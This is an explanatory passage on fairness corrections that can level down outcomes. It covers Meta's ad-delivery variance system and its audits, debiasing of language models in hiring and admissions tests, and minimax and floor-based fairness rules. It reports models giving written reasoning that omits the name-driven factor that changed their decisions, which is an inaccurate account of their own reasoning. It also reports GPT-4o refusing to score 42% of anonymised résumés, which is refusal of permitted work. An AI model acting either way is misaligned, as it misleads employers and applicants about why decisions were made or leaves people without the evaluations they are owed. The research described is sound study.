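Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser. While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The part of the software that decides whether to raise or lower the bid gets a numerical summary of each user but not their sex or race. Baumann and colleagues point out that if the system works, it has the same effect as using those traits directly.

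### Official targets

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads staying within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta exceeded every target between May and August 2024. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance limit | Ads required to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
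| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated these percentages from summary data that Meta supplied. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse received no information about costs, so its reports couldn't show whether the correction made ads more expensive.

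The targets also count impressions, not people. Suppose an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex gets 100 impressions, so the variance is zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. Yet 100 times as many men saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach instead, which is the number of different user accounts that see an ad. Seeing an ad for a job or an apartment once gives someone an opportunity they might not have known about, but seeing it for the hundredth time adds very little.

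Another weakness is that every ad counts equally toward the targets, however many impressions it gets. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes figures for those. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, which would leave almost four-fifths of impressions uncorrected. The settlement allows this, but the calculation isn't evidence that Meta excluded large ads.

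The settlement also sets no minimum for total impressions. Lowering bids for the favored group can therefore be enough to meet the targets, even if nobody in the other group sees an additional ad.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system's effect by running identical ads with and without it. They switched it on by labeling an ad as a housing ad. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so the researchers could not run those without the system and instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to white men.

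The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records. Each audience list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two ads in a pair went to separate but similarly composed audiences so that the ads wouldn't compete in the same auctions. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers tested each of six ads three times for race and three times for sex, which made 36 pairs. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so for the race tests they chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

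The system reduced the racial gap. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by sex needed much less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12.02%. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system changes their bids or costs, so an advertiser who saw higher costs could not have identified the cause.

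Average reach can fall even when one group gains, if another group loses more, so Imana and colleagues broke down the results for the hair ad by group. In four of the six comparisons, both groups saw the ad less. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a corresponding rise for the other.

This is some evidence of leveling down, but the count makes it look stronger than it is. Three of the four cases compared men with women, and only one compared Black with white users. The system corrects for race and sex at the same time, so white users might have gained in some of the runs where both men and women lost. The revised paper also corrects an error in the original figures for men, though Imana and colleagues say their conclusions didn't change.

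Another reason for caution is that each ad had only three pairs of audiences for race and three for sex. The two audiences in a pair may also have faced different competition from other advertisers, and real housing ads might behave differently from ads for shampoo or golf.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used either, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This method itself makes the corrected ads look closer to the eligible shares, because the ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta could match to accounts were split 43% to 57%, which separately supports the estimate. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on the estimate.

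Imana and colleagues also used the hair ad to test Meta's voluntary extension of the system to employment and credit ads. The audience was about 43–44% Black when the ad was labeled as housing, but 55–60% Black when it was labeled as employment or credit, much closer to the 60–65% without any correction. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, and Meta may have set looser ones for the other categories.

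### The cheapest way to equal exposure

Baumann and colleagues simulated this problem a year before the audit. When women's attention was much more expensive than men's, their simulated platform equalized exposure to a valuable ad by showing it to fewer men. Some invented figures show why this is the most profitable choice.

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women see a job ad. The platform loses $1 for each additional woman it shows the ad to, because another advertiser would have paid more to reach her. It loses only 50 cents for each man it stops showing the ad to, because another ad takes the space.

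| People who see the ad (men, women) | Change | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 40 more women | $40 |
| 40, 40 | 20 fewer men, 20 more women | $30 |
| 20, 20 | 40 fewer men | $20 |

A platform that only has to make the numbers equal will choose the last option, which helps nobody. If it must also keep the total at 80, only (40, 40) is possible, and 20 women gain. The platform then pays $10 more than it would have chosen to. Baumann and colleagues conclude that platforms should bear the cost of fairness rather than pass it on to users or advertisers. They also found that equal exposure generally cost the platform much more than equal opportunity, which requires showing an ad to the same share of each group's interested users.

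The simulation leaves out the details of the auction, so it identifies an incentive but doesn't prove what caused the audit's results. A fixed advertising budget can also reduce reach without any leveling down. If reaching a man costs one cent and reaching a woman costs two, two men lose the ad for each woman who gains it. If the budget can't change, those losses are a transfer from men to women. But Meta sets the auction rules and could charge the advertiser less, so whether the men's losses were necessary depends on who is expected to pay for reaching more women.

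Fixing the total number of impressions isn't a complete safeguard either, because a platform could maintain the total by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people. Setting a minimum reach would prevent that.

Paying for fairness might not reduce a platform's revenue. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, a theoretical study, examines a policy in which the platform raises the bid or budget of an advertiser offering an economic opportunity until exposure is balanced across groups. This can increase revenue by making other advertisers compete harder. Forcing the advertiser to bid the same amount for every group may instead weaken competition and widen the gap in exposure.

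### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They made 36 comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority of them, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, and cost less per person reached.

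This result suggests that Meta's method wastes some of the advertiser's money, since another method did better for every group on the same budget. However, the comparison was with Meta's system, so it doesn't show that splitting the budget would leave every group at least as well off as under uncorrected delivery.

Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal exposure. Suppose an advertiser spends $10 advertising to each sex, and 1,000 impressions cost $5 for men and $10 for women. Men would get 2,000 impressions and women 1,000. If the eligible shares are equal, the variance is about 17%, well above the settlement's limit. The advertiser could spend more on reaching women, but would then reach fewer men.

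Most housing advertisers couldn't easily split their budgets between demographic groups. Meta's developer instructions require ads in the restricted categories to go to all genders, and the settlement bars targeting options that directly describe race or other protected traits. Many advertisers also don't know the demographics of their audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for them, using the race estimates it already makes for its own system. Meta already offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically. But the number of campaigns would grow quickly if Meta also had to balance age, disability or national origin.

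### Since the settlement

Meta (2023) said the system's goal was to make the audience that sees an ad more closely reflect the audience eligible to see it. This goal concerns the audience's makeup, not its size. The audit found that the system met the goal for ads labeled as housing.

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the system. The settlement called for a compliance report every four months, but the department's web page on the case lists none after December 2024 and was last updated in January 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had special rules for housing ads in September 2026. Those rules restrict whom advertisers can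 target, and Meta could keep them without continuing to correct who sees the ads.

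## Debiasing language models that favor a group

When language models favor a group in tests of decisions about people, it is often one that human employers and lenders have historically treated worse. Closing the gap can then mean that women or Black applicants lose an advantage, that men or white applicants do better, or both. Most of the studies focus on the gap, but a few publish enough figures to work out whose results changed.

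### Claude 2.0 and 70 decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test on Claude 2.0, the company's own model. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer, in which yes was always good for the person concerned. They varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 versions, then recorded the probability that the model would answer yes.

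Their discrimination score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man:

score = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the group − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the white man

Here *p* is the probability of a yes. If the white man's chance is 50%, a score of +1 means the other person's chance is 73%. Tamkin and colleagues used log odds instead of percentage points because a chance already near 100% can hardly rise, so favoritism would be hard to see.

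Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group in the test, which the paper calls positive discrimination. It also discriminated against people over 60. When only a name indicated race and gender, the favoritism was much smaller, and for Black names it wasn't statistically significant.

Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of both kinds of discrimination. One of the best additions told Claude that considering protected characteristics was illegal, and another asked it to imagine a version of the profile without them. With these additions, the average score was about 0.15, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 54%.

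Tamkin and colleagues recognized that a model could also stop discriminating by giving everyone the same answer. They therefore checked how closely the new decisions tracked the original ones, and found a correlation of about 0.92. This rules out identical answers but not a general decline, because the correlation would be 1 if the added text had lowered everyone's chance of a favorable decision by 20 percentage points. The main results don't include each group's rates before and after the text was added, so they can't show whether white men's chances rose or other people's fell.

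### Adding details about a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that anti-bias instructions often failed when the test looked more like real hiring. They gave models just over 100 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names to suggest Black or White and male or female candidates, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. One of these explicitly ruled out discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

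The average racial gaps were under about two percentage points with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was about 12 points, in the open model Mistral Small 24B. When gaps emerged, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Text from General Motors and the software company Palantir had a similar effect, and deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

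Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed most of the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the name. For example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", describing her IT skills from government work as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Neither explanation alone would have given an employer reason to suspect bias.

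The published rates also show that the gap opened because acceptance fell for both groups, but more for White names. With the simple prompt, Mistral accepted 86% of files with White names and 88% of those with Black names, averaged over the four instructions. With Meta's text, it accepted 34% and 46%.

Simple tests may miss bias partly because they are so easy to pass that a model accepts nearly everyone, leaving few decisions that a name could change. But that doesn't explain the whole difference here, because the gap between Mistral's two rates also grows in log odds, from 0.17 to 0.49.

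### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the models represent race and gender. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Some directions in this space of numbers track a particular concept. The method has four steps, which it applies to race and gender separately:

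1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups and average the activations for each group. Karvonen and Marks used the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues for this.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result, scaled to length 1, is the direction *u*.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

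*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The term *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the direction *u*. If the two groups have average positions of 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves to 4. Its position in every direction perpendicular to *u* stays the same.

The edit reduced the average gap to less than 2.5 points in every setting. It also worked when the files had no names and the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college. The table shows the percentage of files each model accepted before and after the edit, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. The General Motors prompt also included an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates.

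| Model | Employer | White names | Black names | Black lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Meta | 33.9 → 33.2 | 45.5 → 32.7 | 11.6 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | General Motors | 62.6 → 63.1 | 68.4 → 63.3 | 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Meta | 78.5 → 79.5 | 80.7 → 79.1 | 2.1 → −0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | General Motors | 59.2 → 55.6 | 64.5 → 56.1 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Meta | 48.3 → 66.9 | 58.6 → 67.1 | 10.3 → 0.2 |
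| Gemma-3 12B | General Motors | 56.6 → 74.5 | 61.9 → 74.0 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Meta | 81.2 → 86.5 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 3.8 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | General Motors | 75.3 → 82.1 | 77.8 → 82.1 | 2.5 → 0.0 |

Moving activations to a midpoint between the two groups doesn't bring interview rates to a midpoint. Mistral's gap closed almost entirely because its interview rate for Black names fell. With the General Motors text, Gemma-2 accepted fewer people from both groups. Both Gemma-3 models accepted more people from both groups, and the increase was larger for White names.

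Mistral judged each file separately, so rejecting one person didn't free a place for another. In the Meta test, applicants with Black names lost almost 13 points and those with White names gained nothing, which is leveling down. A real employer with few interviews might give the freed places to other applicants, which would make the loss a transfer. The models' answers were a poor guide to selection when places are scarce, because the models accepted more than half of the files even when told to accept only the top 10%.

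Whether Black applicants lost anything they had a claim to depends on the baseline. If Mistral had accepted some of them only because of their names, the lower rate might be close to what they would have got with anonymous applications. This explanation doesn't work for Gemma-3 12B, which accepted both groups at higher rates than it had accepted either before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But with Meta's text, the acceptance rate for White applicants needed to rise only 10 points to match the old Black rate, and it rose almost 19. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judged résumés. It also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral. Nobody knows which applicants were suited to the job, so the higher acceptance rate may not be an improvement.

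The result can also look different when evaluators compare men and women. In the Meta test, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 34% for women and from 36% to 32% for men, although men had been the disfavored group. The men's rate likely fell because half of their files had Black names.

### Prompts that reject everyone

The clearest case of leveling down is in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), which tested two small models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applications to universities and employers. Gemma favored White and Asian names, admitting 62% of White, 58% of Asian, 52% of Latino and 50% of Black applicants to university.

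To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile four names, one for each racial group, and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no). Their BiasScore is 100 times the average standard deviation over all profiles. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions match, 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. The table shows how adding different sentences to the prompt affected university admissions.

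| Added sentence | Gemma: BiasScore | Gemma: admitted | LLaMA: BiasScore | LLaMA: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 14.2 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 0.9 | 99% |
| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 0.1 | Over 99% |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.5 | 4% | 0 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% | 16.5 | 80% |

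The sentence about affirmative action made Gemma reject every applicant, so the BiasScore was a perfect zero even though Black and Latino applicants, who were already doing worst, lost all their places. In hiring, the "very important" sentence had the same effect. The two plainer instructions against discrimination lowered Gemma's acceptance rate and increased the measured bias, more than doubling it in hiring.

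LLaMA got the same perfect score by admitting everyone, although its prompt described a university that accepts only 10% of applicants. That counts as leveling up if places are unlimited, but a model that admits everyone would be useless to an admissions office. Nguyen and Tan caught both failures because they reported the change in the average acceptance rate as well as the BiasScore.

The researchers had looked for prompts that produced racial gaps because they wanted to study how the gaps arise. The experiment therefore shows what an anti-bias prompt can do to a small model, not how often such prompts have that effect. Similar sentences worked well on Claude 2.0, a far more capable model.

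Editing the models gave better but inconsistent results. Nguyen and Tan found the part of the activations that tracked race and replaced it with an average over all races. In admissions, Gemma then accepted 63% of Black and 62% of Latino applicants, gains of 13 and 10 points. The acceptance rate rose 1.5 points for Asian applicants and fell 4.5 points for White applicants. Deleting that part of the activations instead raised every group's rate, which is leveling up.

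But in hiring, the same deletion made Gemma reject everyone. Averaging also failed when the prompt listed the applicant's details in bullet points, cutting acceptance from about 40% to 5% or less in every group. With LLaMA in hiring, averaging reversed the bias and made it larger, as the acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian names and rose from 50% to 85% for White names. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, even with the same model.

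### Why audits disagree about who is favored

In most recent audits, models favor women in hiring. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 and gave those with female names 0.16 points more on average. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

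Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender didn't significantly reduce this gap, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of it. The estimates suggest men's scores stayed about the same while women's fell by roughly 0.14 points. If the employer ranks candidates, men still benefit because their position relative to women improves. If the employer interviews everyone above a fixed score, women lose and men gain nothing. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the files with placeholders, so hiding names could also leave many applicants without a score.

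When a model must choose between two people, any reduction in one group's share of the choices raises the other's. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. When the outcome was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Deleting the gender label but keeping the names reduced women's share to 54.1% and raised men's to 45.9%. When the outcome was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to parity.

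A model can also favor women in one decision and disfavor them in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were 14.5% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But on average, all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women, though the overall gap was less than three cents per dollar. An audit of hiring alone would have missed the pay disadvantage for women in most of the models.

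Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking the models for reasons and adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, but neither reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the rest of the prompt. The bias measure is based on p-values, which indicate how surprising a difference would be if chance alone produced it, so it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether a correction helped one sex or hurt the other.

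Results for race vary even more. In the audits described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favored Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences. Rozado found a tiny disadvantage for white candidates, which disappeared when the prompt left out the ethnicity label.

Some of these differences come from the models. The audits that found a preference for White names used GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma 2B, which are respectively old and very small. Differences in task and prompt probably matter too:

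- **How close the decision is.** A name can tip a borderline case, but it matters less when one candidate is clearly better. Rozado's pairs had different documents, whereas Karvonen and Marks compared identical résumés.
- **How strongly the prompt signals the group.** Claude 2.0's favoritism was larger with explicit labels than with names. Rozado used the most common names for each ethnic group, which may be weaker signals than names chosen to be distinctive.
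- **What else is in the prompt.** Company text created gaps in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. In Rozado's tests of gender in favorable decisions, models chose the first candidate listed 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger effect than gender.

Rozado suggests that models may be fairer when they assess candidates one at a time. That may help, but it isn't enough, since the models in the Japanese study and in the tests by Karvonen and Marks were still biased when they assessed candidates this way.

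The data used to check a correction can also fail to show a remaining disparity. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used a field experiment on age discrimination to study conventional hiring classifiers. Equalizing hiring rates in the training data seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, but a better measurement showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Effects on other groups and on accuracy

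Debiasing can also harm people outside the favored group. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested four methods on predicting which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. One method, an equal opportunity constraint, reduced the typical gap in recall between women and men within a profession from 15.7 to 12.0 points. But it also lowered average recall from 80.6% to 73.4% for women and from 78.7% to 71.4% for men. If an employer used such a program to show job ads to surgeons, more surgeons of both sexes could miss the ads.

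Zhu and colleagues propose a test called xGAP-Debias with two conditions. The group that was worse off before debiasing must not do worse afterwards, and the gap between the groups must shrink substantially. A stricter version also forbids losses for the other group. When they applied the test to each profession separately, no method passed in more than half of the cases. The method that passed most often trained separate classifiers for men and women, but it barely changed the gap. The second condition is needed because a method can satisfy the first by changing almost nothing.

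Reducing one bias can also increase another, which researchers call spillover. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about race, gender, religion or profession. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence and compares the probabilities it assigns to a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one. The combined score is

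score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50

where *L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The best possible score is 100, with *L* at 100 and *S* at 50.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other three types of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks. For example, methods aimed at race lowered the score for race by an average of 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2.

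The score can fall even when stereotyping decreases. Suppose *L* is 90 and *S* is 60, for a score of 72. If debiasing brings *S* to a perfect 50 but reduces *L* to 70, the score falls to 70. The model no longer favors stereotypes, but it is worse at recognizing sensible sentences. StereoSet measures which sentences a model assigns higher probability, so the results don't show that anyone would lose a job or a loan.

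Changing the training data can cause spillover too. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, removed stereotypical sentences or mentions of a group from Wikipedia text, or swapped references to different groups, and trained models on the edited text. Stereotypes about the targeted group declined, but stereotypes about other groups often became stronger, or the models shifted toward the opposite stereotype. Standard benchmarks frequently missed these changes.

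These findings are a reason for caution about the edits that worked in hiring. Karvonen and Marks measured only differences between Black and White names and between men and women. They didn't test whether changing the race and gender directions affected older applicants, disabled people or other racial groups.

### Error, safety margin or justified correction

People disagree about whether developers should remove favoritism toward disadvantaged groups. Tamkin and colleagues left the question open because it depends on wider disputes about affirmative action. They presented their prompts as a way for others to adjust how much a model favors a group.

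This favoritism can be called an error because nobody appears to have chosen it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the average voter, or that the model may have generalized too broadly from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Hoffstedde and colleagues found weaker effects in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama than in the Western commercial models, which fits the idea that training overcorrected, but their experiment couldn't test the cause. The strongest evidence of an error is that models kept favoring Black and female candidates after explicit instructions not to, which is a malfunction whatever an employer thinks of affirmative action.

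A second view is that the favoritism is a safety margin. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models may be "overcompensating" as a precaution when they detect a risk of bias. An employer could argue that no test measures bias exactly, and that wrongly rejecting someone from a group with a long history of exclusion is worse than wrongly rejecting someone else. A small preference would then be prudent, especially if human interviewers later in the process are biased the other way.

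But an employer can't rely on this lead as a safety margin, because its size and direction vary with the model, the prompt and the outcome measured. In Mistral, the lead for Black candidates rose from about 2 points to 12 when the prompt included a company's careers page. Asking the commercial models for reasoning mostly removed the lead. Gemma 2B favored White names, and several models that favored women in hiring also offered them less money.

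The third view is that the favoritism corrects for real disadvantages. If two people have identical résumés but one had to overcome more to earn theirs, that person may be more able. A preference could also compensate for discrimination elsewhere. But the models' preferences don't match either purpose well. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so a correction should matter most for management jobs. In the Japanese study, the preference for women was strongest for secretaries, and it also appeared for nurses. Claude 2.0 favored several disadvantaged groups but disfavored older people, who also face discrimination at work.

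Defenders can reply that a rough correction is better than none, because race and gender still affect people's chances. This argument is more convincing if an employer has evidence of bias at another stage of its own hiring. The employer could then address that stage directly, or openly choose a preference and check its size. A name doesn't show what obstacles an applicant has faced, and a rejected applicant can't challenge a preference that doesn't appear in the model's explanation.

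Even people who agree that the favoritism is an error can disagree about the remedy. In the Meta test, editing Mistral removed unequal treatment by reducing interviews for Black applicants without increasing them for white applicants. If the employer could interview more people, it could instead have invited everyone whose file succeeds under at least one of the two names, as described earlier. At least 45.5% of applicants would then have received an interview.

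## Fairness rules based on minimum standards

A program can satisfy a parity rule by doing worse for one group, because the rule covers only the gap between groups. Some researchers have instead proposed rules about how well a program must do for each group, or rules that exclude models with avoidable losses. These prevent some kinds of leveling down, but most still allow losses for the better-off group.

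### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group's outcome rate to reach a stated floor. If *r* is a group's rate and *t* is the floor, the designer looks for the most accurate program for which

*r* ≥ *t* in every group

Which rate to use depends on the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest recall for cancer screening, where the main harm is a missed case. For police face matching, where the main harm is a false match, they suggest precision, the share of flagged people who are true matches. Lowering Group A's rate doesn't help a program reach the floor unless it allows Group B's rate to rise.

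They demonstrated the rule on the Adult dataset of 1994 census records by trying many pairs of cutoffs for men and women. They kept only the pairs that no other pair beat on both accuracy and a fairness score. When the score was the gap in selection rates, men's rate kept falling as the gap narrowed. When the score was the lower of the two selection rates, women's rate rose and men's stayed where it was. Once women's rate reached men's, raising the lower rate further meant raising both together.

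For a given gap, a program that levels up is typically less accurate than one that satisfies a parity rule, because it can't also reverse uncertain decisions in the better-off group. Accuracy also falls quickly as the floor rises. More than 75% of people in the Adult data have low incomes, so a program that gave everyone the favorable result would be wrong about most of them.

Setting a lower minimum reduces accuracy less. Mittelstadt and colleagues also raised women's rate only to the level it had reached under demographic parity, and left men's rate unchanged. This program was more accurate than the one that enforced parity. In the earlier example with a gap of four acceptances, this approach corresponds to accepting two more people from Group B and rejecting no additional people, which loses 0.3 expected correct decisions, compared with 0.6 under parity. Women do as well as under parity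 and men do better, but a gap between their rates remains.

The curves come from the training data because results on new data were noisier. They show how the rule works but not how reliably a floor would hold for new applicants. The method also needs separate cutoffs for each group, which US law forbids for employment tests.

### The lowest possible worst error

Minimax fairness sets no fixed floor. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model *h* that makes the largest group error as small as possible:

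minimize over *h*: the largest of error₁(*h*), error₂(*h*), …

Suppose a hospital can choose among four programs, and Groups A and B are the same size.

| Error (A, B) | Average error | Largest error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 20% | 30% | 20 points |
| 18%, 24% | 21% | 24% | 6 points |
| 22%, 24% | 23% | 24% | 2 points |
| 26%, 26% | 26% | 26% | 0 |

Ordinary training would produce (10, 30), and a rule of equal errors would require (26, 26). Minimax allows (18, 24) or (22, 24), and both groups do better under either than under equal errors. Diana and colleagues show that no group can do worse under minimax than under equal errors. If every group has an error of 26%, the largest error is also 26%, and the minimax model's largest error can't be higher.

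This guarantee applies when minimax is compared with equal errors, not with the original program. Moving from (10, 30) to (18, 24) raises Group A's error by eight points to lower Group B's by six. If these four programs are the only options, Group A's loss is a transfer of accuracy to Group B.

Minimax also ranks (18, 24) and (22, 24) equally, although the second is worse for Group A and no better for Group B. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a version that minimizes the average error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling. A ceiling on error is a floor on accuracy, so this is a minimum rate constraint. A ceiling of 25% leads to (18, 24), while a ceiling of 30% keeps the original program.

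The algorithm finds a minimax model by training repeatedly on weighted data. After each round, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(*η* × error), where *η* controls the size of the adjustment, so a group with a higher error counts for more in the next round. The final program picks at random among the models from all the rounds. It doesn't need to know anyone's group, which matters for credit and insurance. The algorithm also works when groups overlap.

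The results of minimax also depend on which error is minimized. If the only goal is to minimize the worst group's rate of missed cancers, a program that flags everybody is perfect. And if one group's records are so poor that its error can't fall below 40%, pure minimax does not penalize errors of up to 40% in any other group. Tanji and colleagues note that minimax is repeatedly criticized for this focus on a single group. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper about a fairness toolkit, notes that minimax training can also produce solutions indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. For example, a network that makes no errors on its training data has already minimized the worst group's error there.

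### Measuring each group against its own potential

One way to account for hard-to-predict groups is minimax regret, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's results and the best that any available model could do for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) shows that this can leave a group worse off than a baseline that gives everyone the same prediction. The paper predicted the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone, which was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement over the baseline for non-white workers. For white workers, it did worse than the baseline, by 74% of the improvement that had been possible for them.

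Their alternative is to maximize the smallest relative improvement across groups:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

In North Dakota, both groups then got 57% of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues prove that this rule leaves no group worse off than the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the model with the highest minimum can't score below zero for any group. But the baseline predicts the same income for everyone, which is such a low standard that a group can meet it and still lose a great deal compared with the program already in use.

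### Searching only among efficient models

In the table of four programs, (22, 24) and (26, 26) aren't Pareto efficient, because (18, 24) is better for at least one group and worse for neither. BADR, the method that Tanji and colleagues developed, looks for the efficient model with the best score on whatever fairness metric the designer chooses. It has two levels:

minimize over weights *λ*: unfairness(*w*)

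where *w* is the model that minimizes *λ*₁*F*₁ + *λ*₂*F*₂ + …

*F*₁ is the first group's average loss, the weights add up to 1, and changing them changes which groups the training favors. If every weight is positive, the trained model must be efficient, because a model that was better for one group and worse for none would have a lower weighted total, and training would have found it instead. The guarantee fails if the weights also depend on the outcome, as they do in the reweighing method from IBM's toolkit.

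Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of choosing the weights. They used logistic regression on 102 samples of US census data about employment and commuting, with men and women as the groups. Unfairness here means giving different predictions to similar people.

| How the weights are set | Accuracy on new data | Unfairness on new data |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 |
| Same weight for each group | 76.4% | 0.343 |
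| More weight for smaller groups | 76.3% | 0.347 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| All weight on one group | 75.9% | 0.318 |

BADR reduced unfairness by about 14% compared with equal weights, with almost no loss of accuracy. Unfairness scores varied a lot between samples, with standard deviations of about 0.10. In 40 tests of predicting quantities such as grades, BADR again had the lowest unfairness and a slightly larger error than equal weights. Every method was less fair on new data than on training data, but the gap was smallest for BADR. Tanji and colleagues leave open how far an improvement found in training carries over to new data. The guarantee relies on simple models with well-behaved loss functions, so it doesn't extend to large neural networks.

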